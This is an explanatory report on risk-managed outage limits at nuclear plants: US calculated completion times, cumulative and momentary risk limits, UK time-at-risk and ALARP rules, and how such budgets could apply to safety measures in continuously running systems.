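The pump's return does not restore the original deadline, because the risk from the two days with both machines out stays in the total. The outage must now end when the total reaches 10⁻⁵, which happens before the 30-day maximum. Twelve hours is also a fairly long time to spend in a state that nobody has assessed. In this example, those hours add 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 7 percent of the limit, before the operators need to know their new deadline.

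A plant cannot reset its accumulated risk by repairing one machine just as another breaks. Under the industry's 2006 draft guideline, *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (Pietrangelo, 2006), the total returns to zero only when every covered machine that has been out of service beyond its ordinary completion time is working again, or when the plant has reached a condition in which it does not need those machines. Until then, all the outages count toward the same 10⁻⁵ limit. The draft also forbids a plant from factoring in the chance that workers will finish the repair before an accident happens.

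Plants can meet the 12-hour deadline because they do much of the calculation beforehand. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant that tested the programme for the industry, kept a database of precalculated completion times for about 20,000 combinations of unavailable equipment, according to NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007). If the plant entered a state not in the database, the operators called a PRA engineer, who was on duty or on call at all hours.

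### What counts as broken

A plant may use a calculated time only while the system can still do its job, assuming nothing else fails. The example plant meets this condition when one of its two diesels is out. If both are out, the operators must follow the much stricter ordinary rule, even if the PRA shows a small risk. The programme therefore lets a plant operate without redundancy for longer than before, but gives it no extra time once the function itself is lost.

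It can be hard to decide whether a system has lost its function. A machine is "inoperable" if it fails to meet any requirement in the licence, and some inoperable machines still work. A pump might deliver slightly less water than the licence requires but enough for every accident in the PRA. Under the 2006 draft, the plant could treat such a pump as working in the calculation if engineers understood the fault and did not expect it to get worse. This makes the estimate more realistic, and it also gives the plant a longer deadline based on its own engineers' judgement. Some NRC staff opposed the idea, and the staff revised part of their evaluation before the ACRS considered it. Inspectors now have instructions to check that a plant can justify any decision to count inoperable equipment as functional.

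Common cause failure posed a similar difficulty, because an owner may need days or weeks to rule out a shared defect. The 2006 draft told plants to assume in the meantime that everything not declared inoperable was working, and to consider extra precautions. The staff defended that approach to the ACRS subcommittee in 2007, arguing that plants already had to investigate whether a fault extended to other machines.

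The present rule is stricter. If the investigation is unfinished when the ordinary completion time ends, the plant must either include the higher chance of a shared fault in its calculation or take compensating measures that the calculation does not already include. Those measures must support the equipment that can do the broken machine's job and, where practicable, reduce the chance that this equipment will be needed.

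The choice between these two options can change the deadline a lot. In the earlier example of common cause failure, one diesel's breakdown raised the other's chance of failing from one in 100 to about one in nine. If half of the diesel's risk increment came from accidents in which both engines fail, including that higher chance would raise the increment about sixfold and cut the calculated time from 36.5 days to six. Taking extra measures instead would leave the deadline at day 30. An owner who wants to keep running therefore has a reason to prefer the extra measures, and the rule does not require them to offset all the risk added by the possible shared fault.

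### Adding up the extensions

Once the diesel is working again, the count returns to zero, and the 10⁻⁵ limit applies afresh to the next outage. The programme therefore also requires a periodic review of the risk that the extensions have added. Under NEI 06-09-A, a plant must show that the programme adds less than 10⁻⁵ a year to its CDF and less than 10⁻⁶ a year to its LERF, and that its total CDF and LERF are below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ a year. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets the same limits for small permanent increases in risk. If the example plant had two 30-day diesel outages in a year, the time beyond the first 72 hours of each would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in total. The plant would fail the review, even though each outage was within its own limit.

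This comes close to a cumulative risk budget, but the review counts only the time a plant runs beyond the ordinary completion times. The example plant's routine outages add 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If all its equipment has a 72-hour completion time, only the last four days of each of its two seven-day diesel repairs count, and together they add 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The review leaves out the other three-quarters of the year's outage risk. This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what the programme has changed, since the plant could already have those shorter outages under its old licence, but it does not show the total risk from the plant's outages.

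Exceeding the yearly figure also has milder consequences than exceeding the limit for one outage. A plant that runs out of calculated time must shut down, whereas one that goes over the yearly limit, as Thadani explains, handles this through its corrective action programme, its normal system for recording and fixing faults. The review may also come late, since the 2006 draft allowed up to two refuelling cycles between reviews, or three to four years for a reactor that refuels every 18 or 24 months. Inspectors now look for closer tracking. Under NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since 1 September 2026, they check that the plant totals the risk of its extensions over 52 weeks.

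George Apostolakis, who chaired the ACRS subcommittee, asked in 2007 whether it was consistent to judge these totals by Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide covers changes that raise a plant's risk rate above its baseline, while the programme adds up the risk from separate extensions as they happen. Dividing the total by the length of the period makes the units match, but if a plant has one long extension every few years, the result depends heavily on whether the review covers one year or four. For the example plant, a year with two 30-day outages would exceed the limit by half, but the four-year average would be well within it if the other three years had none. The 52-week period is therefore an important part of the rule, because it keeps a high-risk year from being averaged with low-risk ones.

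Apostolakis asked the staff to address the question before the full committee. In April 2007 the committee agreed that the guideline's requirements were acceptable (Banerjee, 2007, *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Risk-Informed Technical Specifications*).

### The separate duty to manage maintenance risk

Every operating US reactor, whether or not it has joined the programme, must also follow the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65). Paragraph (a)(4) of the rule requires the operator to assess and manage the increase in risk from maintenance before starting it. The requirement covers testing, preventive maintenance and repairs. It also covers outages that end within the ordinary completion time, which the review of extensions does not cover.

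The two sets of requirements use the same risk thresholds but differ in what happens at the upper one. Under the industry's guideline for the Maintenance Rule, a high calculated risk calls for more supervision and precautions, and a plant would not normally enter such a state by choice. Under the calculated-time programme, a plant that reaches the limit no longer meets its licence condition and has to shut down. The Maintenance Rule covers a wider range of equipment, though, and its test is whether a machine can do its job, whereas the test in the licence conditions is whether it meets every formal requirement. A plant using a calculated time has to comply with both sets of requirements.

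After an unexpected failure, operators must assess the risk promptly, but without delaying work to stabilise the plant or restore the equipment. If they restore the equipment before doing the assessment, they need not do it. This is sensible for the people handling the failure, but it means that the risk of a short but dangerous state may never be calculated unless the NRC decides to do so afterwards.

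Inspectors examine at least ten risk assessments a year at a site with one reactor. For calculated times, they check that the PRA's baseline has no equipment out for maintenance. They also walk through the plant to confirm that equipment listed as available in the model is available. Under the procedure, they should give priority to plants that use new PRA methods, and an outage whose risk is less than a tenth of the thresholds may not be worth examining. Skipping such outages saves effort, but a badly underestimated risk could also appear to be that low.

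When an inspector finds a mistake in a plant's estimate of outage risk, the NRC grades it by the size of the error. Under the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since May, an analyst subtracts the plant's estimate from the correct figure. A difference below 10⁻⁷ is minor. Larger differences are graded, in increasing order of seriousness, green up to 10⁻⁶, white up to 10⁻⁵, yellow up to 10⁻⁴ and red above that.

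If the example plant had overlooked the failure of its cooling-water pump, it would have underestimated the outage risk over the two days by 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is a white finding. The finding would fall to green if the plant had taken one or two kinds of compensating measure for other reasons. The agency treats one or two kinds as reducing the risk by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, and three or more kinds as reducing it tenfold. It uses this rule of thumb because it generally cannot calculate the benefit of some measures. A plant could therefore get the same credit for a precaution that achieves very little as for bringing in another generator, as long as the risk calculation had not already included the measure.

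### The pilot plant and the suspension

South Texas was a favourable place to start. Most of its safety systems have three separate sets of equipment, or trains, while many plants have two, and each reactor has three emergency diesels. Its PRA already covered fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds as well as breakdowns inside the plant. The owner first applied in August 2004 and resubmitted the whole application in June 2006. The NRC reviewed it together with the industry's guideline and approved the guideline in May 2007.

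The staff visited the plant to check that it was ready. They found the preparations adequate overall, but the PRA did not fully cover the equipment in some licence conditions, so the owner had to exclude those conditions until it improved the model. The owner generally made cautious assumptions, but it had not finished analysing the uncertainties at the time of the audit.

The pilot went further than the standard programme does today. Under the old licence, losing two of the three trains in many systems required an immediate shutdown. The amendment instead let the plant keep operating for a calculated time, even with all three trains inoperable if the system still functioned and the model could be used to identify which functions had been lost. In a three-train system, the one remaining train may be enough, but at a plant with only two trains, the same wording could allow a whole system to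 be out of service.

At the ACRS subcommittee's meeting in March 2007, one member asked whether it was still worth permanently lengthening the fixed completion times once a plant could calculate its own, and the NRC staff thought it might become unnecessary. South Texas told another member that it had not found any of the fixed times to be too long, so the programme would only ever add time at that plant. The staff said they had considered abolishing the fixed times but had kept them in the licence for practical reasons. If somebody discovered a fault in the risk model during an outage, the operators could use the fixed times to decide how long they could keep running.

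In March 2012 the NRC announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that TSTF-505 was available as standard licence wording for other plants to copy. On 15 November 2016 it suspended its approval of that version, Revision 1. While reviewing applications from individual plants, NRC staff had found that the wording did not properly reflect the precautions and limitations that came with NEI 06-09-A (Cusumano, 2018, *Draft Revsied Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*). The wording would have let plants use the method without all the conditions under which the NRC had accepted it.

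Cusumano lists the licence conditions for which each applicant must show that the system keeps its function and that the probabilistic risk assessment models it properly. Plants that want calculated times after a loss of function cannot use the final version of the NRC's evaluation, which accompanies Revision 2 of July 2018. Some licences may still allow such times, since under the 2026 inspection procedure inspectors check for additional restrictions at plants whose conditions include loss of function. In December 2023 the NRC approved a further change to the programme's wording, TSTF-591. Three months later TSTF (2024) reported an error in the marked-up licence text.

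The NRC examined each plant's PRA before approving its application to join the programme, but then did not regularly check that the model still matched the plant. Plants replace pumps and change procedures, and failure rates drift, all of which can affect the calculated times. An NRC working group visited eight sites with approved risk programmes and found that they generally kept their models adequately up to date. But much of the work depended on informal contacts and the knowledge of individual engineers. In some cases, staff had left equipment failures out of the model's data without sufficient justification, and some possible types of failure were missing. Inspectors now have guidance on checking how plants maintain their models. Plants on the programme must update their PRAs at least once every two refuelling cycles, and correct any error that significantly affects a calculated time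 as soon as practicable.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how often plants use the programme. The 2006 draft requires a plant to log when each extension begins and ends, what else was out of service and how much risk built up, but its list of records does not include a public report. The industry has publicised individual cases. NEI's *Calvert Cliffs Plant Keeps Generating Clean Power Thanks to Risk-Informed Regulations* describes how the Maryland plant kept generating electricity while it worked on a piece of equipment. The writer had helped power companies adopt such rules, and one success does not show whether plants use calculated times once a decade or several times a year, which is the pattern a cumulative limit is meant to control. If plants published the 52-week totals that inspectors already check, anyone could see which frequency was closer to the truth.

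### Palo Verde under the same rules

Palo Verde had not yet joined the programme when its diesel failed in December 2016, so its owner had to ask the NRC for one-time extensions. Under a calculated time, Unit 3 could have run until 14 January 2017 at the latest, when the outage reached 30 days. It ran for 57 days with the diesel out of service. The 30-day maximum limits how long a plant can keep running without its owner asking the NRC for more time. The longer outage would still have been possible under the programme, because any owner may apply for a licence amendment.

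The review panel criticised the owner's risk estimate for leaving out other equipment outages during the repair. The programme would have dealt with this by making the owner add any such outage to the deadline calculation when it happened, which might have brought the deadline forward. The owner would also have had to account for a possible shared fault by the end of the ordinary ten-day completion time, either in the calculation or with extra measures.

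Troy Pruett's objection about a large pipe break during a grid failure would still have applied. Unit 3 could handle that accident with one working diesel as long as nothing else went wrong, so it would have met the programme's condition about loss of function. The accident was also too unlikely to add much to the calculated risk. Anyone who agreed with Pruett that the plant should not depend on a single diesel for two months would probably have doubts about one month too.

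The programme would also have changed who made the decision. Pruett could file his objections because the owner needed the NRC's permission to keep running, and the agency had to give its reasons. With a calculated time, the owner would have made the decision for the first 30 days, using a method the NRC had approved beforehand, and inspectors could have checked its work during the outage or afterwards. This is much faster and spares NRC staff from reviewing an emergency application in a few days. But disagreements about how much risk is acceptable then have to be settled when the NRC approves the programme, before anyone knows which machine will break.

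## Why a yearly total also needs a ceiling on momentary risk

A limit on total outage risk counts a small increase lasting weeks the same as a large one lasting hours if the rate multiplied by the time is the same. In the earlier blackout figures, the grid fails once in 20 years and a diesel fails once in 100 attempts. If batteries, portable generators and the operators' actions save the core in four blackouts out of five, having one diesel out adds about 10⁻⁴ a year to the risk of core damage, because the grid, the other diesel and those last defences must all fail. With both diesels out, only the grid and the last defences must fail, and the increase is 10⁻² a year, or one accident in 100 years.

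Running with one diesel out for 36.5 days therefore adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage, and so does running with both out for 8.8 hours. Both use the same amount of a cumulative budget.

### Are the two outages equally acceptable?

The argument for treating the two outages alike is that their expected harm is the same. People living near the plant face one chance in 100,000 of an accident either way, and a rule that forbids one outage and allows the other can make them less safe. Suppose workers could repair the diesels' shared fuel line in four hours with both engines out, which would add 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of an accident. If they had to keep one engine available throughout, the work might take 30 days and add 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. Banning the four-hour job would then nearly double the risk from the repair.

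The main argument for a ceiling is defence in depth. If the plant loses the grid with one diesel generator out, the other can still start automatically. With both out, the plant depends on batteries and on people connecting portable equipment. If the risk model omits a weakness in these last defences, the plant has no other source of emergency power to compensate.

The risk from the two-diesel outage also depends much more on the schedule and on conditions that day than the risk from the one-diesel outage does. If the two-diesel work overruns by a day, its risk rises by 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, to nearly four times the planned figure. An extra day added to the 36.5-day outage with one diesel out raises that outage's risk by less than 3 percent. A storm that made grid failure 20 times more likely for one day would multiply the risk of a two-diesel outage during it by 20, but would raise the risk of the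 36.5-day outage by only about half. Operators can reduce this problem by scheduling planned work for a calm day, but they cannot choose when equipment breaks.

Some errors in the estimate count against the longer outage. The risk it adds depends on the surviving diesel, and a shared defect like the one in the earlier example could make that risk about 11 times the estimate. The two-diesel outage has no surviving diesel, so its estimate cannot be wrong in this way. A high risk rate therefore does not always make an estimate less reliable, but it does leave little time to discover that the estimate is wrong.

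With one diesel out, the total takes 3.65 days to reach 10⁻⁶, the point at which the calculated-time programme requires compensating measures. With both out, it takes 53 minutes. The programme allows operators 12 hours to recalculate after an unexpected failure. If they took all 12 hours with both diesels out, the outage would have added 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than the whole limit, by the time the recalculation was due.

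The expected-harm argument is correct if the figures are correct and the work finishes on time. A momentary ceiling, which limits the risk rate however short the outage, protects against wrong figures and late work. However, it will sometimes rule out a quick job that was the safer choice.

### The American ceiling

The US programme for calculated completion times includes such a ceiling. According to the NRC, NEI 06-09-A bars a plant from voluntarily entering a state in which its CDF exceeds 10⁻³ a year or its LERF exceeds 10⁻⁴ a year. The NRC describes the programme's limits as consistent with NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guideline for managing maintenance risk under the Maintenance Rule.

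The ceiling applies to the plant's whole risk rate, including the baseline. With one diesel out, the example plant's CDF is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about an eighth of the ceiling. With both out, it is ten times the ceiling. The ceiling only prohibits operators from voluntarily entering a state above it. A breakdown can also put the plant in such a state, and other rules have to determine how quickly operators must leave it.

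A ceiling on the rate also guarantees some time to react. At a CDF of exactly 10⁻³ a year, the example plant would reach the 10⁻⁶ threshold for compensating measures in about nine hours and the 10⁻⁵ limit in 3.7 days. A regulator who wanted operators to have at least a week before reaching the limit could set the ceiling on the increase in CDF at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

Many plants also use colour-coded warnings. *Configuration Risk Management*, an EPRI tutorial (Weglian, 2026), describes a simple version in which yellow starts at twice the baseline risk, orange at ten times and red at 20 times. Plants never enter red voluntarily. A safer plant reaches these thresholds with a smaller increase in risk. The diesel outage multiplies the example plant's CDF by six, which is yellow. If the owner halved the baseline by preventing accidents unrelated to the diesels, the same outage would multiply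 CDF by 11 and turn orange, although it would add no more risk than before.

One solution in the tutorial is to derive the warning from a cumulative figure. For example, yellow could start at the rate that would add 10⁻⁶ in seven days, which is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Improving the baseline then makes a warning less likely. Weglian reports that most US power companies are moving to cumulative thresholds, and that momentary thresholds are typically much more conservative. The change removes many warnings about brief, minor increases in risk, but it makes a separate ceiling on momentary risk more important because a cumulative measure does not immediately show that the rate is very high.

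### Time at risk in the United Kingdom

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts more weight on the reasons for an outage and the protection that remains. Its inspectors judge plants against ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). Principle NT.2, "Time at risk", covers periods when the risk is higher than usual, such as maintenance that requires workers to disconnect a safety measure. The full principle is "There should be sufficient control of radiological hazards at all times."

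Under its guidance, an owner cannot justify a higher risk by its short duration alone, and should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer period. The period of higher risk should be as short as reasonably practicable. The owner also needs a way to reverse the work or regain control if something goes wrong, a contingency plan in case that fails, and monitoring to confirm that the plant is in the state assumed in the analysis.

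ONR also has a test that works much like a ceiling. The analyst calculates the risk as if the temporary state lasted all year and compares it with the Basic Safety Levels, above which ONR considers a risk unacceptable. Owners should avoid exceeding one of these levels, even briefly, except in special circumstances justified in advance. For accidents that would give someone outside the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, enough to make early death a concern, the level is 10⁻⁴ a year.

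With one diesel out, the example plant's LERF is 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, well below that level even if every large early release gave such a dose. With both diesels out, LERF would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, six times that level, if the same share of core damage accidents led to large releases. The British test would therefore normally rule out the two-diesel outage, as the American ceiling does. The one-diesel outage would pass, but the plant's owner would still have to show that nothing more could reasonably be done to reduce the risk.

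That requirement comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which obliges employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* sets out the usual test, which the courts developed from a 1949 case about a coal mine. An owner must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty applies however small the risk is, and whether or not the owner can afford the measure.

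Suppose the owner could hire portable generators that cut the risk increment of the 36.5-day outage from 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The outage risk would fall by 6 × 10⁻⁶. If an accident would do £100 billion of harm, an invented figure, the generators would avoid an expected £600,000 of harm. The law sets no number for gross disproportion, but a former head of the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. With those factors, the owner could refuse the generators only if they cost more than £1.2 million or £6 million respectively. A 10⁻⁵ limit alone would not require the generators, because the outage already meets it. ONR accepts calculations like this only as part of a wider argument.

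The British approach can therefore require precautions that a numerical limit would not, but it depends on judgement and gives an operator less certainty in advance. ONR is now revising it. The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the restrictions on short duration and averaging, and suggests live risk monitors to track the plant's state. But it is looser than the 2014 text in that it excludes routine maintenance from the focus of the time-at-risk principle and drops the advice to avoid brief risks above a Basic Safety Level. ONR (2026) plans to publish the final version by the end of the year, and to update its risk framework after a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk reports.

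### Splitting one outage into several

A 40-day diesel repair at the example plant would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than the limit for one outage. The owner could patch up the engine after 20 days, declare it working, and take it out of service again a week later to finish the repair. Each of the two outages would add 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the limit, but the yearly total would still include the full 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

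Splitting risk across resets can also keep the cumulative count below a threshold. Any cumulative measure needs a reset rule, and Weglian says the count could reset every week, to match the work schedule, or when the risk falls close enough to the baseline. The cumulative thresholds in the tutorial are 10⁻⁶ for yellow, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for orange and 10⁻⁵ for red. With a weekly reset, a diesel outage would reach 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ each week and stay yellow. The diesel could be out all year and add about ten times a yearly budget of 10⁻⁵ without the warning ever turning orange.

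Short jobs may also go uncounted. The yearly review of calculated completion times leaves out the first 72 hours of each diesel outage. If the owner divided a 30-day overhaul into ten three-day jobs, the risk recorded in the review would fall from 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ to zero. The real risk would rise, because workers would take the engine apart and put it back together ten times.

One remedy is to count outages by cause. All the time a machine spends out of service for the same fault or planned job counts as one outage, even if the machine returns to service in between, until workers have fixed the fault and the machine has run reliably for a set period. The two 20-day halves then count as one 40-day outage, which exceeds the limit. The owner still benefits from returning the engine to service before a storm, because the days when it works are not counted.

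Under this rule, someone has to decide whether two failures have the same cause, and the owner may not know, as at D.C. Cook. A sensible default is to treat a repeat failure soon after a repair as the same outage unless the owner can show otherwise. This will sometimes penalise an owner for bad luck, but the opposite default would reward owners for not investigating. The ONR draft warns inspectors about a related tactic, in which owners repeatedly extend a period of higher risk. It also says a safety case should not focus on changing how often an activity takes place simply to lower its annualised risk.

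### Spending what is left

A budget can also encourage people to use all of it. If the example plant has used 4 × 10⁻⁶ of its 10⁻⁵ by November, the remainder would cover almost 22 days with one diesel out. The owner could move an overhaul from the next refuelling shutdown into December, while the reactor is running, and stay within the limit. If owners do this every year, the average yearly risk rises to the regulator's intended maximum.

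Owners do have a financial incentive to move maintenance out of refuelling shutdowns, because they can then sell more electricity. But Weglian reports that equipment performance also improved and unplanned shutdowns became less common after the industry combined this practice with the Maintenance Rule. Using part of the budget for maintenance may therefore reduce risk later. If a regulator treated every use of the budget as a failure, owners would have a reason to postpone useful work.

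A better response is to require the owner to explain why the work in each planned outage is necessary, why the plant should do it while running, and why it needs that much time. An owner applying to the NRC for a longer completion time must already state the reason and show that the extent of the change is needed. Applying the same test to individual outages would stop an owner from citing unused budget as a justification. The UK's ALARP duty has this effect, because staying under a numerical level does not end the obligation to look for further precautions. The paperwork should be proportionate, since a five-hour monthly test does not need the same case as a three-week overhaul.

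### Four limits together

A workable rule combines a limit for each outage, a limit on the total, a momentary ceiling and a minimum set of safety measures that must always be available during operation. The minimum set is necessary because a PRA can assign a low risk to a state with no protection against a rare accident. If a large pipe break happens once in 100,000 years, losing every pump that could cope with it adds at most 10⁻⁵ a year to the risk. Running the plant in that state for a month would add only 8.2 × 10⁻⁷.

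The table applies the four parts to the example plant, with limits of 10⁻⁵ for each outage and for the year, and a CDF ceiling of 10⁻³ a year.

| Planned outage | Added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One diesel out for 20 days | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Allowed, if the yearly total has room and the owner has a good reason |
| One diesel out for 40 days | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Exceeds the limit for one outage |
| Three separate 20-day diesel outages in a year | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Exceeds the yearly total |
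| Diesel and feedwater pump out together for one day | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Exceeds the momentary ceiling |
| All pumps for a large pipe break out for 30 days | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Breaks the minimum set |

The US programme has a version of each part, but its yearly total leaves out the ordinary completion times and its ceiling leaves out breakdowns. The NRC does not allow calculated completion times after a loss of function, and this rule serves the same purpose as a minimum set of working safety measures.

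A breakdown can still remove part of the minimum set without warning. The rule must then specify how the plant reaches a safe state and how quickly. Immediate shutdown may be the wrong response if the missing equipment is needed to remove heat afterward. ONR makes a similar exception for ageing plants whose risk it judges intolerable. It expects the owner to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative.

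## Applying the budget to systems that never stop

The owners of most American reactors can catch up on maintenance during refuelling stops. Candu reactors, a Canadian design, refuel while running, so their owners get fewer such chances. World Nuclear News' *German, Canadian reactors set new world records* reports that Darlington 1 in Ontario ran for 1,106 days before its owner took it offline for inspections and maintenance in February 2021. World Nuclear News' *Chinese Candu reactor sets operating records* reports that a Candu at Qinshan in China ran for 738 days until May 2025. An online service or a city's water supply may have no planned stops.

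If a system never stops, every test and repair of its safety measures takes place while people depend on them, so all of that work counts against the budget. There is also no natural date to restart the count. Designers have to prepare for this. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems in refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) required facilities for testing during operation wherever planned stops were further apart than the tests.

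### Rare demands and constant hazards

The risk added by an outage depends on how often the safety measure has to act. A diesel generator may go years without being needed for a grid failure, whereas railway signals keep trains apart all day. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, accounts for this by assigning each safety function a mode of operation. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) defines these modes for the process industry. In low-demand mode, the function has to act at most once a year, and in high-demand mode, more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

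For low-demand functions, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function will fail when needed. For continuous functions, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The standard divides both scales into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
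| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in 100 allows 10⁻² hazardous events a year, or about 10⁻⁶ an hour. The failure probability and the hourly rate each fall at about the boundary between levels 1 and 2 in their own column. High-demand functions don't fit neatly into either scale. IEC 61508 uses PFH for them, while IEC 61511 accepts either measure and gives no guidance on choosing.

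A fire pump shows how an outage changes the risk in low-demand mode. In an example from *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a fire breaks out once every 20 years. The pump fails to start 2 percent of the time and has about a 3 percent chance of breaking down during the three hours it takes to put out a fire. The combined chance of failure is 5 percent, which means one uncontrolled fire in 400 years. If the pump is out of service, every fire is uncontrolled, and the rate rises to one in 20 years. A week without the pump therefore adds about a 1 in 1,100 chance of an uncontrolled fire.

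When demands are more frequent, each hour of outage adds more risk and testing becomes harder. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate this for a valve that opens when pressure builds up in a gas system, with a mechanical device as backup. If demands rise from two to 20 a year, the valve has to be ten times more reliable to keep the same overall risk, and the number of tests needed rises from about four to 36 a year. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and suggest also counting the valve's correct responses to real demands as tests. This would help an operator whose system never stops, since a test may take the valve out of service.

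In continuous mode, the hazardous event follows a dangerous failure almost immediately, so multiplying a risk rate by the length of the outage no longer works. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which the 2016 edition replaced, allowed a plant to keep running during a repair if the faulty part had a working spare. If there was no spare and the function operated in demand mode, the plant could run for the repair time assumed in its reliability calculation, as long as temporary measures reduced the risk at least as much as the missing equipment had. A plant that lost a continuous-mode function with no spare had to reach a safe state before the hazardous event could occur.

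An operator who met the rule on temporary measures exactly would have no added risk to count against a cumulative budget. A budget is looser than the rule because it accepts some added risk so that operation can continue.

For a continuous-mode function, a budget can only cover the loss of a spare. Suppose two controllers each keep a chemical reactor from overheating, and each fails dangerously once in a million hours. While one is out for repair, a failure of the other causes an accident, so the accident rate is about 10⁻² a year. The operator can deduct that risk from the budget for each hour of the repair, as usual. The standard effectively requires such a spare in more cases when demands are frequent. Lundteigen and colleagues note that at level 2, high-demand and continuous functions must tolerate one hardware fault, while low-demand functions need not.

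A safety measure can also be in constant use even though the accident that the budget covers is rare. For example, a filter might block 10,000 dangerous requests a day, each with a one in 365 million chance of leading to a serious accident if it got through. If the filter failed, minor harm would start immediately, but serious accidents would occur at a rate of 10⁻² a year. The filter therefore works in continuous mode for the minor harm, which needs an immediate response, but the operator can use a budget for the serious accidents. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) points out that PFD and PFH both depend on how often the function fails, so an analysis based on frequency works in any mode. The risk rate also works in any mode.

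These measures were developed for hardware that wears out and fit software less well. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software fails because of its design, so random failure rates cannot measure its safety and can distract engineers from the design faults. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* contains a partial answer. A program may fail every time on a given input, but if inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. That argument holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same, and new users or a determined attacker can change that mix.

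According to the same text, the standard defines PFD as the share of time a function is unavailable, so software that is always running has a PFD of zero even if it often gives the wrong answer. An outage budget also leaves out those mistakes, so the analyst has to include them in the risk rate with everything working.

### An allowance of 88 hours

The rest of this section uses an invented service that runs all year and has one main safety measure. Serious events occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year when the measure works and 10⁻² a year when it does not. The risk increment is 9.9 × 10⁻³ a year, so each hour without the measure adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the cumulative risk budget is 10⁻⁴ a year, the operator can run the service without the measure for about 88 hours a year, so the measure must be available 99 percent of the time.

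Using the whole budget doubles the service's risk, since normal operation already contributes 10⁻⁴ a year. Making the safety measure ten times better would cut that contribution to 10⁻⁵, but the allowance would stay at 88 hours because nearly all of the added risk comes from the unprotected rate. To get more hours, the operator needs a second layer that works while the main one is out. If that layer halved the unprotected rate, the allowance would roughly double.

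The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission recommends a stricter target and applies it directly to availability. Its *Reliability Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) recommends a reliability of at least 0.999 for a reactor's two shutdown systems, containment and emergency core cooling. For a standby system, that corresponds to about 8.8 hours out of service a year. Operators must also identify scheduled periods out of service when they monitor performance.

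Dividing the example budget evenly into 30-day periods allows about seven hours of outage in each. That prevents a long outage, but also rules out a one-day repair, even in a year when nothing else has gone wrong. The annual budget would allow the measure to be out continuously for more than three and a half days.

### When the count starts again

A calendar year is the easiest period to administer, and the Canadian regulator uses it to calculate observed reliability. But an operator could use all 88 hours at the end of December and another 88 from midnight on New Year's Day. The measure would be out continuously for just over a week, and the service would take on two years' worth of added risk in that time without exceeding the limit.

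A rolling window, which always covers the most recent 365 days, closes this gap. An hour of outage on 10 March stays in the total until 10 March of the following year. But an operator who uses the whole allowance in one bad week has none left for almost a year. A service that never stops would have to run for that time without even a short test outage. People under that pressure may hide outages or persuade themselves that a fault does not count.

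A shorter rolling window restores the allowance sooner but does not quite enforce the annual limit. With an allowance of seven and a quarter hours in any 30 days, an operator could take the measure out for the full allowance at the start of each 30-day period, 13 times in a year, totaling about 95 hours.

A refilling allowance avoids the long wait. The operator starts with a store of permitted risk, which refills at a steady rate up to a cap. Network engineers use the same method, called a token bucket, to allow short bursts of data while limiting the average flow. The most the operator can use in a year is the full store plus a year's refill, so the cap and the yearly refill together must not exceed the annual budget. A cap of 88 hours with a refill of 88 hours a year would allow 176 hours in one year, as the calendar method does. A cap of 22 hours with a refill of 66 hours a year would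 allow at most 88 hours, and would return about 11 minutes of allowance a day.

| Method | Longest single outage | Most outage in any 365 days | When the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 177 hours | 177 hours | 1 January |
| Rolling 365 days | 88 hours | 88 hours | A year after each hour of outage |
| Rolling 30 days | 7 hours | 95 hours | 30 days after each hour of outage |
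| Refilling, with a 22-hour cap | 22 hours | 88 hours | 11 minutes a day |

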